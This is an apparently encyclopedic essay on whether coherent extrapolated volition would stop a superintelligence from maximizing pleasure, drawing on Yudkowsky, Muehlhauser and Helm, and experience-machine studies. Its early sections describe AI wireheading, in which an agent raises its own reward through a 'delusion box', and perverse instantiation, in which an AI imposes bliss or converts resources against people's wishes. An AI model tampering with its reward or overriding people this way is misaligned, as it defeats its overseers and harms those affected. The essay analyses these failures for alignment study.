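# Whether coherent extrapolated volition would stop an AI from maximizing pleasure

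## Pleasure-maximizing AI and the proposal to follow idealized wishes

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the proposal that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, had thought for longer and were more like the people they wish to be. A superintelligence is a machine much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed CEV in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as an alternative to giving such a machine a fixed list of moral principles.

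Pleasure seems a natural candidate for such a list, perhaps as its only entry. Hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only suffering is bad in itself, still has defenders among philosophers, and it seems short enough to write down as a goal. Yet most descriptions of a world that a powerful machine has optimized for pleasure strike readers as horrible. CEV contains no rule against building that world, but its supporters expect it to avoid doing so because they think better-informed people would not want such a world.

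### Three meanings of wireheading

The word "wireheading" goes back to a 1954 experiment in which the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner ran a wire into the reward center of a rat's brain and let the rat send current through it by pushing a bar. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, takes this experiment as the original case. Wireheading in this sense means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain, without the events that normally cause it. Writers on AI have extended the word to cover three different situations.

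One problem is that an AI may wirehead itself. Reinforcement learning trains a program by sending it a numerical reward, and a program that can reach the source of that number may raise it directly. Hibbard describes a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau in which an agent has access to a "delusion box", a device that lets it raise the reward it observes. Ring and Orseau showed that reinforcement-learning agents will choose to use the box. Hibbard's remedy is to define the agent's goal over its model of the outside world, so that raising the number without changing the world does not help it reach the goal. CEV would not fix this problem, because an AI that wireheads itself has stopped pursuing the goal its designers intended, even if that goal was CEV.

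Another is an AI that imposes bliss on people. It works as designed, its goal concerns pleasure in people's brains rather than its own, and nobody asks those people for their consent.

Hibbard explains that he does not take up methamphetamine because he predicts that it would change his motives until he no longer valued his health or his relations with his wife, and he judges that change by what he cares about now. This reasoning leads him to refuse the drug only because he already cares about things other than pleasure. Someone who cared only about pleasure, and who expected the drug to permanently deliver more of it, could reason the same way and take it. Under CEV, an AI follows humanity's idealized wishes and has no independent ground for refusing them. If those wishes favored bliss, supplying it would be correct by CEV's own standard.

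### What an AI told to maximize pleasure might do

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) contains the best-known worked example of the worry about imposed bliss. Muehlhauser and Helm ask the reader to imagine a genie that will return in fifty years, collect a consistent set of moral principles and enforce it throughout the universe until the end of time. They think a superintelligence would share two of the genie's properties. The genie has unprecedented power to rearrange matter, so it uses methods that people don't expect. It also follows the principles literally, without the common sense that a human listener would bring to them.

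Hedonistic utilitarianism is the theory that one ought to maximize pleasure minus suffering. Muehlhauser and Helm expect that the genie, if given this theory, would turn all available resources into identical copies of the smallest possible mind, each endlessly repeating the most pleasurable experience possible.

The minds are tiny because the AI gets the most total pleasure from minds that produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. Let *M* be the resources the AI controls, *m* the resources one mind uses, and *p* the pleasure one mind feels. Total pleasure is (*M*/*m*) × *p*, so the AI chooses the kind of mind with the highest ratio of *p* to *m*. A body, a memory, friends and a varied life all add to *m*, so the AI leaves them out unless they increase *p* at least proportionally. It would be a remarkable coincidence if human beings had the highest ratio of all possible minds, so the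 final outcome includes nobody now alive.

An AI that maximized only human pleasure would keep humans around but would not obviously make their lives better. Muehlhauser and Helm draw on the neuroscientists Wayne Aldridge and Kent Berridge, who reported in 2009 an emerging consensus that pleasure is not itself a sensation. The brain encodes a sensation, such as a sweet taste, as one pattern of neural activity. Hedonic hotspots, in the ventral pallidum and elsewhere, then add further activity, called the "pleasure gloss", that makes the sensation pleasant. If the gloss is separate from the sensation, a machine can produce pleasure without providing anything worth enjoying. It might use drugs, neurosurgery or nanotechnology to add the maximum gloss to everything people feel. Or it might restructure their brains so that only one experience is pleasant, and choose an experience that is easy to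 arrange, such as lying motionless on the ground.

If pleasure includes anything that functions as a reward signal, a pleasure-maximizing AI would again create trillions of tiny minds, each raising its signal to the highest number it can.

A machine intelligent enough to maximize pleasure might see that people hate the result and carry on anyway. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher and a leading writer on the subject, holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He calls the general fault perverse instantiation, which *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes as a system achieving its task in an unexpected and bad way. The paper, a history of the field, also shows how badly patches can work. A machine told to make a million paperclips and then shut down can never be wholly certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason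 to convert the planet into equipment for recounting them. A designer who adds "but keep people active" to "maximize pleasure" should expect similar trouble.

Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they cannot predict exactly what a pleasure-maximizing machine would do. They conclude only that our dislike of such worlds suggests that pleasure is not the only thing we value. The thought experiment does not answer a convinced hedonist, who can reply that the dislike is a prejudice and comes from looking at the loop from outside, when its whole merit lies in how it feels from inside.

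Yudkowsky's 2004 essay describes a cruder failure. An AI trained to make humans smile, he wrote, may acquire a goal that tiny smiley faces satisfy, and go on to tile the solar system with them. The designers wanted people to be happy but used smiles as the sign of happiness, so they never gave the AI the goal they meant, and the result contains no pleasure at all. The machine in Muehlhauser and Helm's example does produce a great deal of pleasure. That is exactly the goal its designers meant to give it, so the fault lies in their choice of goal.

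Yudkowsky thought that an AI built with a foolish goal was much more likely to kill people than to trap them in contentment, because designers careless enough to choose such a goal would mostly botch the engineering too. He allowed that a designer might, though it was unlikely, solve the engineering and still choose badly. He illustrated this with *With Folded Hands*, a science fiction story in which robots protect humans from all pain and distress at the cost of their liberty. CEV addresses only the problem of choosing a superintelligence's goal, and the essay leaves the technical work of making the AI pursue that goal to be covered elsewhere.

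Yudkowsky also argued more generally that goals like these leave out most of what people care about. He represented what a person cares about as a sum, *U*₁ + *U*₂ + *U*₃ and so on, with a term for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. A programmer who gives a machine ten commandments transfers rough copies of ten terms at best, and the machine then ignores *U*₁₁ through *U*₂₄₅ entirely. He conceded that human psychology does not really run on such functions, so the formula only illustrates what is lost. In these terms, a programmer who tells an AI to maximize pleasure copies just one term.

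### Volition and the 2004 proposal

If the list is that long and nobody can recite it, the machine has to learn it from people in some way other than asking them. Yudkowsky starts with a puzzle about what it means to help someone. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but his helper knows the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would honor his request but leave him with an empty box. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision. Fred's *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

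In this case, one missing fact separates the two. Yudkowsky then gives a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what the code of a safe AI should look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, but he already has wishes that bear on the question. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that filled the solar system with paperclips. To learn what a person in Fred's position would want, the AI would have to calculate it from a detailed model of his mind. That calculation is the extrapolation, and the idealized Fred whose wishes the AI tries to predict is his extrapolated self.

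CEV idealizes everyone's wishes by working out what humanity would choose if its members "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Further conditions are that people had grown up together and that the AI acts only where their wishes agree. The programmers would write only the first version of the procedure, called the initial dynamic, which could then replace itself with whatever it found people wanted. Muehlhauser and Helm, who recommend the approach, place CEV among the full-information theories in philosophy, according to which what is good for a person is what that person would want for their actual self if fully informed.

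Yudkowsky was writing in May 2004 at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he had founded in 2000 and which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012. He complained that other people's proposals for AI morality consisted of a few great principles, with no way to change course if the principles were wrong, as he thought some surely would be. Racial segregation on American buses was within living memory, and he asked which customs of 2004 would soon look as bad. Building the makers' morals permanently into a machine would preserve their errors indefinitely. He also thought that programmers deserved no bigger vote than anyone else, and that consulting all of humanity would give rival groups less reason to fight over who built the machine.

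He later wrote an undated account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, for Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment. It illustrates the first point with the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to aim for glorious deaths in battle. It also cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things good in themselves, which includes pleasure among more than 25 entries, and adds that even this list is certainly incomplete.

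Yudkowsky declined to write any commandments into the initial dynamic, and a ban on wireheading would be one. He left out even a bill of rights because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. So any protection against an AI imposing pleasure on people has to come from the extrapolation.

### The proposal's standing since 2004

Yudkowsky said his essay was out of date within two days. He added a note that he had confused CEV as a first procedure for finding out what future people want with CEV as a pleasant arrangement for people to live under. He did not withdraw the proposal, though he warned that he might. Burden and colleagues describe the proposal as more a design philosophy than a blueprint, which seems fair, since the essay specifies no algorithm.

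His larger change of mind was about timing. On Arbital, he describes CEV as the ideal thing to do with an autonomous superintelligence, for a team already extremely confident that it can align one on a complicated target. He considers it unsuitable for the first advanced AI that anyone builds, which should instead be a "Task AGI", a very capable system that carries out limited jobs. A project's members might agree to attempt CEV with their second. The reasons are practical. CEV gives the machine an open-ended mission with nobody directing it, and the goal refers back to itself. Even a phrase like "know more" is complicated and value-laden, so the designers might need an AI that reliably understands what they mean before they could tell it to carry out CEV.

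Yudkowsky was blunter in June 2022, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He called CEV "unworkable" for a first attempt, saying human values are too complicated to teach an AI in one try, let alone write by hand. He thought the main alternative, an AI that accepts correction from its operators, was also unworkable, though less so.

Both texts object to trying CEV too early, but neither says that it misdescribes a good outcome, and people still use it to describe one. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an entry on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this discussion happens, notes that the term often refers to what an idealized version of a single person would want, without reference to an AI project. Habryka (2026) uses it that way in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*. He guesses that even Putin would want a world full of flourishing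 beings if he had wisdom and knowledge and no need to cling to power. Several commenters disagreed, some because they expect cruelty to survive reflection. CEV's answer to pleasure maximization depends on whether people would choose wireheading, and one participant had a hunch about this. The participant thought that some people might choose it, but would be surprised if a majority did.

Other recent work keeps only part of CEV. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner, but aims at helping people flourish now and does not assume that their ideas of flourishing extrapolate to a single endpoint. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also prefers idealized wishes to present ones, but adds fixed constraints, such as honesty, that those wishes cannot override. In its example, an AI following CEV would tell a benevolent lie if it concluded that idealized humanity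 approved, while an AI under the constraints would not, whatever anyone wanted. Imposed bliss raises the same problem with far more at stake, and CEV's initial dynamic includes no such constraint.

Would CEV, then, stop an AI from maximizing pleasure? The argument that it would needs four premises:

1. People want more than pleasure.
2. They would still want more than pleasure after idealized reflection.
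3. Those wishes would agree closely enough to guide the AI.
4. The extrapolation finds these wishes and does not manufacture them, as an AI would if it rewired people to want whatever is easiest to provide.

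## How the extrapolation is meant to rule out imposed bliss

Yudkowsky defined CEV in one long sentence, which he called poetic, and then explained it clause by clause. Most clauses name a change that the AI makes to its model of a person before it works out what that person wants. He described the ideal behind the calculation as reaching into a mind and inserting new knowledge, having the person sit and think for a year, or seeing what they believe after fifty more years of growing up. The AI predicts the result without doing any of this to the actual person, and it includes only the features it can predict with fairly high confidence.

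Suppose that Ines, a bus driver with a teenage daughter, is offered an operation that would give her intense pleasure that never fades. She would do nothing else and want nothing else, and machines would keep her body healthy for centuries. At the end of a bad week, she says yes. That is her decision, and an AI following CEV would go on to calculate her volition.

### One person's answer, clause by clause

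If Ines *knew more*, she would have the facts that bear on her choice. She may believe that her daughter would hardly miss her, or that no doctor can treat her back, and she may be wrong about both. She may also refuse to hear about her daughter, even though she would be appalled to learn what became of her. In a similar case from Yudkowsky, Fred won't discuss whether the diamond might be in box B but would be indignant to find box A empty. Knowing more could also push Ines towards the operation, because she would then know how the pleasure on offer feels, and she has never felt anything like it.

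If Ines *thought faster*, she would get further with the facts she has. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would prefer a neat method using three ropes and a teddy bear. Ines may want the operation mainly to stop hurting and get some sleep, and with more thought she might find a way to do both and keep her life.

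The later account on Arbital restates this clause as the ability to consider all the arguments. But things other than arguments can also change a person's mind. LessWrong's page on *normative extrapolated volition*, the moral theory behind CEV, mentions rotating patterns of pixels that might effectively hack a human brain. It proposes applying the standards people would themselves endorse for separating valid arguments from things that merely change minds. A one-minute sample of the bliss would probably change Ines's mind, but it is hard to say whether it would do so by informing her or by hacking her brain.

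The next clause, *were more the people we wished we were*, draws on second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. Muehlhauser and Helm give the example of Ryan, who no longer desires his wife after a brain injury and wishes that he did. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says he wants to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Likewise, if Ines wishes she were someone who stays with her daughter through bad weeks, the AI should give less weight to her urge to escape. But someone who has spent years trying to be free of craving and restlessness might see the operation as a shortcut to becoming the person they hoped to be.

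People also change one another's minds, so CEV includes the clause *had grown up farther together*. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to model Ines among other people, rather than predict who she would become if she made her decisions alone in a padded cell. He hoped that this would capture the social forces that make people kinder. Muehlhauser and Helm call this provision "especially vulnerable" but do not explain why. One concern is that a society in which the operation was fashionable could lead Ines to choose it as easily as a kind society could lead her to refuse it. Yudkowsky allowed the procedure to ignore social influences that people would judge not worth extrapolating, such as the most appealing trash television. That helps only if people would judge a fashion for bliss the same way.

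Under *extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated*, the AI first works out which of Ines's desires she would want it to count. She might not want it to count a craving for oblivion at four in the morning. Yudkowsky saw a danger of circularity here. The AI can't usefully ask which definition of wisdom Ines would choose if she were wiser, because the question already assumes a definition. It can ask which definition she would choose if she knew more and thought faster, then put the next question to that improved Ines, keeping track of how far she has moved from the original. Because the calculation has to start from Ines as she is now, a blissful Ines's approval of the operation counts only if the present Ines would accept the steps that lead from her to the blissful one.

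The remaining clauses concern the procedure as a whole. *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted* allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself. Two clauses about convergence and coherence restrict the AI to wishes that people share. LessWrong quotes Yudkowsky's clarification that extrapolated wishes need not be coherent. The AI acts on the coherent parts and keeps acceptable options open elsewhere.

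None of these clauses mentions pleasure. Each could change Ines's yes to a no, and several could do the reverse, so any reason to expect a no must come from what human minds contain.

### The argument from recoil

Yudkowsky made his main argument in reply to people who feared that the rest of humanity was rotten and that its extrapolated wishes would be too. He noticed that such critics imagine the AI doing something horrible and then say "Yuck". In his view, the extrapolation uses the part of the mind that says "Yuck", not the part that imagined the horror.

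Readers who reject Muehlhauser and Helm's universe of tiny ecstatic minds do so because of some process in their brains. An AI following CEV models that process along with the rest of their minds, and predicts how they would respond to such a universe after more information and thought. If they would still be disgusted, the AI does not build it. An AI maximizing pleasure could make the same prediction, but the prediction would not affect its plans.

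The argument is attractive because nobody has to foresee and forbid every bad outcome. Yudkowsky called this an escape hatch built into the procedure: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now."

However, he acknowledged that disgust is an unreliable guide. If Americans of 1800 had seen America in 2000, he wrote, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He was certain that something in a good future would horrify people alive today. A sound extrapolation would therefore discard some, but not all, of our disgust, and a convinced hedonist thinks it would discard our disgust at the ecstatic minds, just as it would discard the disgust at interracial marriage.

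The two cases seem different because the revulsion of 1800 depended heavily on false beliefs about race, while a reader can know exactly what the tiled universe contains and still reject it. But that reader doesn't know how those minds feel from the inside. The recoil argument works only if the disgust would survive that knowledge, and premise 2 includes that assumption.

Permanent bliss is also a problem for any test based on regret. Fred regrets choosing box A because he still wants a diamond after opening it, but the operation would remove every wish that could lead Ines to regret it. If the AI checked only whether people would scream afterwards, imposed bliss would pass more easily than almost anything else it could do to them. So the objection has to come from people who consider the bliss before it changes them.

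### The argument from many drives

Yudkowsky expects people to object to imposed bliss because they care about many things besides pleasure. His examples include fairness, self-reliance, moral argument and juvenile mischief. A programmer who picks pleasure as the AI's goal copies only one human value. Under CEV, the AI instead models whole minds, in which all of these values are at work, so the programmer doesn't copy any of them directly. An outcome that gives up all the others for pleasure ought to provoke objections on many separate grounds.

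A hedonist can answer that people value these other things only because they lead to pleasure. Arbital's *Complexity of value* proposes testing this by looking for a better way to produce pleasure. A little more freedom usually makes people a little happier, so an AI with limited power that cares only about happiness might give them some. A very powerful one would find it more efficient to create a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, and would have no further use for freedom. If someone thinks those brains are missing something, then they valued freedom for more than the happiness it brought. This test is good but not decisive, since a lifelong association between freedom and happiness could produce the same reaction.

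The same page describes a designer trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When corrected, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and when corrected again, a human living in a simulation. The designer explains that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. The designer has to keep supplying new information because no answer follows from the earlier ones.

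Arbital supports this with a counting argument. Suppose an exact description of what people value takes 1,000 bytes. There are far fewer 990-byte strings than 1,000-byte strings, so hardly any 1,000-byte string has an equivalent even slightly shorter. A principle as short as "maximize pleasure" is therefore very unlikely to be equivalent to the full description. This argument would be convincing if human values resembled a string picked at random, but evolution produced them, perhaps by attaching one common reward to many different activities. A hedonist believes that human values are among the rare strings that can be compressed. Arbital concedes that it has no central demonstration that every such simplification fails.

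It adds that an AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might produce none of the value, rather than 95 percent of it, if the missing part were the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the result.

Psychologists have not agreed on how many motives humans have (Aunger, Foster and Curtis, 2021). Talevich, Read and colleagues (2017), in *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives*, gathered 161 from the literature and grouped them by how similar people judged them to be. The broadest groups were meaning, communion and agency. Aunger, Foster and Curtis, in *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives*, used evolutionary theory to predict 15 motives. They found 14 of these in the answers of 500 people in the UK, including curiosity, justice, play and nurture, but did not find comfort. Yudkowsky's "hundreds" looks like the high end of a range that depends on how finely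 one divides motives, but neither study reduces them to one.

A list of motives does not show which things people want for their own sake, but research on values comes a little closer. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* draws on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who mapped 57 values on a circle so that conflicting ones lie far apart. "Pleasure" and "enjoying life" fall on the opposite side from "meaning in life" and "inner harmony". If people wanted meaning only for the pleasure it gives, we would expect the two to be closer together.

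All this evidence concerns people as they are, and extrapolation might leave them with fewer values. Muehlhauser and Helm count this as an advantage. They ask whether a person free to choose their preferences would still demand regular doses of ice cream, and suggest that reflection may replace the accidents of evolution and culture with something simpler and more consistent. Simpler values would be easier to give to an AI. But if reflection can remove a taste for ice cream, a hedonist can hope that it will remove everything except pleasure. The number of human drives is a good reason for a programmer not to write the list of values by hand, but a much weaker reason to think that the list will still be long after reflection.

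### Doubtful extrapolations and the distant veto

An AI that predicts what people would want after fifty years of growth will often be uncertain. Yudkowsky proposed three measures of this uncertainty, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace.

*Spread* is unpredictability. If the AI can predict only that Fred has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his volition about the banana is spread out.

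*Muddle* is self-contradiction. Fred's volition is muddled if he would not want the banana on getting it but would complain on not getting it.

*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the wish once it was explained. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in hindsight. At a long distance, they would not understand it at all.

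If a reminder about her daughter is enough to make Ines refuse the operation, the extrapolation has moved only a short distance from who she is now. It has moved a long distance if it reaches a future Ines who wants the operation for reasons the present one could never follow.

The idea of muddle doesn't fit permanent bliss well. Fred is dissatisfied whether or not he gets the banana, but Ines may well be satisfied either way, glad to have refused or blissfully content if she accepts. She would endorse either of these incompatible futures once she was living it, and Yudkowsky's banana example doesn't show how to resolve such a conflict.

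One of his later suggestions for helping people with muddled preferences carries a risk here. On Arbital he describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He suggests measuring how much the person would enjoy each slice and offering the most enjoyable. He rejects giving pepperoni to a vegetarian who would like the taste, so enjoyment can break a tie but not override a principle. This tiebreaker is sensible for pizza, but if the AI used it whenever someone's wishes about bliss were muddled, it would choose the operation every time. His other suggestions, such as letting people choose their own toppings, avoid the problem.

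The AI also needs a rule for how much doubt to tolerate. Yudkowsky thought that in everyday life, people should extrapolate a friend's wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree, because they extrapolate badly and like to interfere. He was willing to let an AI extrapolate further, but wanted it to act more readily to prevent something than to bring it about. Spread, muddle and distance would weaken an extrapolated "do this" much faster than an extrapolated "don't". The AI would also need less agreement to keep humanity out of a narrow range of futures than to steer it into one.

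In his example, there is an 80 percent probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. This may not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

The rule offers strong protection when applied to bliss instead of cheesecake. A world of permanent pleasure is a very narrow target, and the extrapolated selves who want it may be very distant from people today. Even if there were an 80 percent chance that those selves would prize bliss for incomprehensible reasons, the AI could not impose it. At most, it might preserve the technology in case people wanted it later. An equally incomprehensible objection from equally distant selves, however, could be enough to make the AI hold back. The rule would therefore help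 even if premise 2 were in doubt, and would fail only if support for bliss were strong, predictable and possible to explain to people today.

Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky removed the rule from the procedure's required core. He distinguished CEV as an initial procedure from CEV as a pleasant arrangement to live under, and moved the rules about coherence and influence to the latter, among what he called auxiliary dynamics, which people could choose to add later. He worried that if large changes needed very wide agreement, humanity might never escape the programmers' mistakes. He therefore argued that a sufficiently strong win among extrapolated wishes should be able to rewrite the initial procedure entirely, and he allowed the old rules back into that procedure only if they did not interfere with that.

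Without the rule, a positive command such as supplying bliss would no longer have to meet a higher standard than an objection to it. If the distant selves who favored bliss won strongly enough, they could replace the whole procedure with one that supplied it. The same change made other protections optional, including a preference for a few universal background rules over optimizing every detail of individual lives. That preference would have been hard to reconcile with an AI adjusting everyone's pleasure. Yudkowsky guessed that people would write a bill of rights into the successor procedure, but this also depends on what their extrapolated selves want.

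Some safeguards remain. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI must not guess, and should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely. Yudkowsky also considered a Last Judge, a person who could see the predicted outcome and stop the AI but not edit its plans. He said in the questions at the end of the essay that he would not object to a first procedure that looked for agreement among medium-distance wishes while respecting "long-distance vetoes", but he never restored the veto as a requirement.

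### Why the AI cannot simply forecast future opinion

A designer might try to avoid all this by asking the AI what people will think in a thousand years and having it act on the answer now. One objection in Arbital's account is that the AI's own actions will affect what people come to think, so it would partly be choosing the opinion it was supposed to discover. In 2004, Yudkowsky was still working on a version of this problem in CEV, which involves predicting a future that its own output helps to shape.

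The other reason applies even if the AI does nothing. In a thousand years, people might have "accidentally blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains". If so, an accurate forecast made today would show a contented population. An AI that followed the forecast would conclude that people favored bliss and give it to them now.

Yudkowsky treats a change in someone's values as a guide to their volition only if it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding themselves better. A related example on LessWrong is a pill that makes whoever takes it want to kill people. Taking the pill does not make killing right, because "right" still refers to the extrapolation of the mind that person had before. By the same reasoning, Ines's delight after the operation is not evidence that she should have it.

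The word "accidentally" is important in the Arbital passage, because if the people of the far future chose bliss after learning the facts and weighing the arguments, the AI should respect their choice.

It is also unclear how the AI would keep the accident out of its own calculation. The conditions on Arbital include better "self-control or self-modification ability", and the 2004 ideal includes decades of further growth. If the modeled Ines can edit her own mind during those decades, she might stumble into bliss just as the future population did, and the AI would then take her approval as her volition. To prevent this, the AI would need a rule for which changes people can make to themselves and still count as better versions of who they were. Yudkowsky acknowledges part of the difficulty when he says that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a self should control the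 others, but he leaves that question open.

### What the four premises support

With the procedure in view, the argument that CEV would stop an AI from maximizing pleasure can be stated more exactly. Let *b* be any outcome in which the AI has maximized pleasure by acting directly on brains and the other things people value are gone. For each person *i*, let *W*ᵢ be what that person wants now and *E*(*W*ᵢ) what their extrapolated self would want. Let *C* be the part of all the extrapolated wishes that coheres. The premises are then:

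1. For most people, *W*ᵢ ranks some achievable alternative above *b*.
2. For most people, *E*(*W*ᵢ) also ranks some achievable alternative above *b*.
3. These extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough that *C* ranks an achievable alternative above *b*.
4. The AI calculates *C* correctly, and has not altered anyone's wishes to make *C* easier to satisfy.

An AI that acts on *C* will therefore not bring about *b*. This conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone. Premise 2 is the main reason to believe premise 3, and premise 1 is evidence for premise 2. A survey in which people turn down a pleasure machine directly supports premise 1, but it is much weaker evidence about what an AI following CEV would do.

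The conclusion has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the AI will not impose bliss that people would reject on reflection. On the strong reading, it will not bring about bliss at all, even if people would want it on reflection.

The premises support only the weak reading, because they depend on what people are like. If a population's extrapolated selves all wanted Ines's operation, Premise 2 would be false of them, and an AI that calculated and followed their wishes without error would give them permanent bliss.

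Yudkowsky accepted this kind of risk. He called it "a real possibility" that a selfish majority might vote to allow the torture of artificial minds, but he refused to adjust the procedure to prevent it, because he thought a designer determined to make CEV come out "right" might as well abandon it. He also said he would decline to help people get certain things even if they coherently wanted them, and he thought a CEV should decline too. But he presented this only as his own opinion and did not write such a refusal into the initial dynamic.

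Even people who want more than pleasure might endorse something close to *b*. Suppose someone's wishes formed a sum, with total pleasure counting in direct proportion to the resources spent on it and everything else bringing diminishing returns. If *x* is the resources devoted to pleasure and *y* the resources devoted to everything else, suppose the outcome's value is *x* + 100 ln(1 + *y*). Each further unit of *x* adds 1, while each further unit of *y* adds about 100/(1 + *y*), which falls to 1 when *y* reaches 99. After that, every additional unit should go to pleasure, which gets about 90 percent of the resources if there are 1,000 units and 99.99 percent if there are a million.

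An AI following wishes like these would leave Ines her daughter and her bus route and fill nearly all the rest of the universe with ecstatic minds. People could therefore want more than pleasure and still have wishes that lead to such a universe. However, human wishes may look nothing like this formula, and people might strongly object to such a universe even if it left their own lives alone.

To get the strong conclusion, a designer would need a constraint that does not depend on anyone's wishes, such as the fixed limits in *Position*, which cover accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. A designer could exclude *b* in the same way, before the AI calculated what anybody wanted. The limits in *Position* would not exclude *b* on their own, since an AI could describe permanent bliss truthfully and provide it where the law allowed. A specific ban would exclude it, but would carry the risk that kept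 Yudkowsky from writing a bill of rights. If hedonism turned out to be true, the ban would prevent the AI from ever producing the best possible outcome, even if everyone came to understand that it was the best and asked for it.

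## Evidence that people want more than pleasure

Premise 1 requires only that most people prefer some achievable future to one with nothing but pleasure in it. It can be true even if people love pleasure and would accept some offers of artificial bliss.

Most of the direct evidence comes from a thought experiment that philosophers have put to students and online volunteers. Neuroscientists have also shown that the brain can produce desire without enjoyment.

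### The experience machine and the discovery pill

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. Neuropsychologists would stimulate a person's brain so that the person seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached. Nozick asked whether anyone should plug in for life. Rowland (2017) quotes the passage in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*.

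Nozick presumed that most people would refuse to enter the experience machine. If they would, they seem to care whether they really write the novel, and a pleasant life in the tank lacks something they want. Philosophers long treated this as nearly refuting hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain affect how well a person's life goes for them. Nozick's 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces, removes some practical reasons for refusing. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, everyone else may use them too, and users forget that they entered.

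Yudkowsky came to a similar view in an argument with the futurist Greg Stock, recounted in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). Stock had predicted in a talk that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky told him that they were probably possible but that he wouldn't take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much more fun that real science could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take one.

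He thinks full value takes both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it, and the pill supplies only the joy. He doesn't think discoveries matter when nobody enjoys them, and he sees no value in a screensaver making beautiful pictures that nobody will ever see. It would disturb him if people fell in love with mindless simulations, even if they never found out. He wouldn't enter such a simulation himself, even with a second pill to make him forget that he had.

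Yudkowsky also explains why the pleasure that comes with our choices doesn't prove that we choose for the sake of pleasure. If he gets a headache while writing a blog post and takes ibuprofen, he ends up in less pain, but that may not be his most important reason for taking it. To reduce all value to happiness, a hedonist would have to show that happiness is the only consequence that matters in every decision. This claim is much stronger and much harder to prove than the claim that happiness nearly always matters.

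Yudkowsky accepted Stock's prediction about what he would enjoy and still refused the pill, so his refusal doesn't depend on doubting how good the pill would feel. But he is only one person, and he has a theory to defend.

### Surveys and status quo bias

In August 2012, the philosopher Dan Weijers gave Nozick's 1974 experience machine scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he reports that 66 of them, about 84 percent, preferred reality.

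Many of the reasons people gave for refusing were poor evidence against hedonism. About a third of those who refused ignored some condition of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would go wrong. Another 9 percent said it would be depressing to come out of the tank every two years to choose new experiences, as the 1974 version requires, a reason any hedonist could give. Ten percent exaggerated the story, for example by calling the machine scary or unnatural. Weijers attributed these answers to overactive imagination, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's main reasons for staying out.

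Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested whether philosophers are immune to such mistakes and found them only slightly more consistent than lay people across different versions of the experience machine thought experiment. Among those who chose reality, 46 percent of the philosophers and 39 percent of the lay people had rejected the thought experiment's terms or added to them.

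Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's choice. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a stranger comes to the door, apologizes for a mix-up, explains that the householder's whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether they would like to be unplugged. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, most of them should choose to be unplugged.

De Brigard asked 24 students about each version. When the life outside was in a maximum-security prison, 87 percent chose to stay in the machine. When it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half chose to stay. In another version, he told them only that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, and 59 percent chose to stay.

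*If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (De Brigard, 2010) attributes these answers to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. People want to keep the life they believe or imagine they have always had, whether it is in reality or in a machine. De Brigard concludes that refusing Nozick's offer is no evidence that people value contact with reality. He makes the case again in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), adding risk aversion as an explanation and pointing to users of the virtual world Second Life who find fulfillment there.

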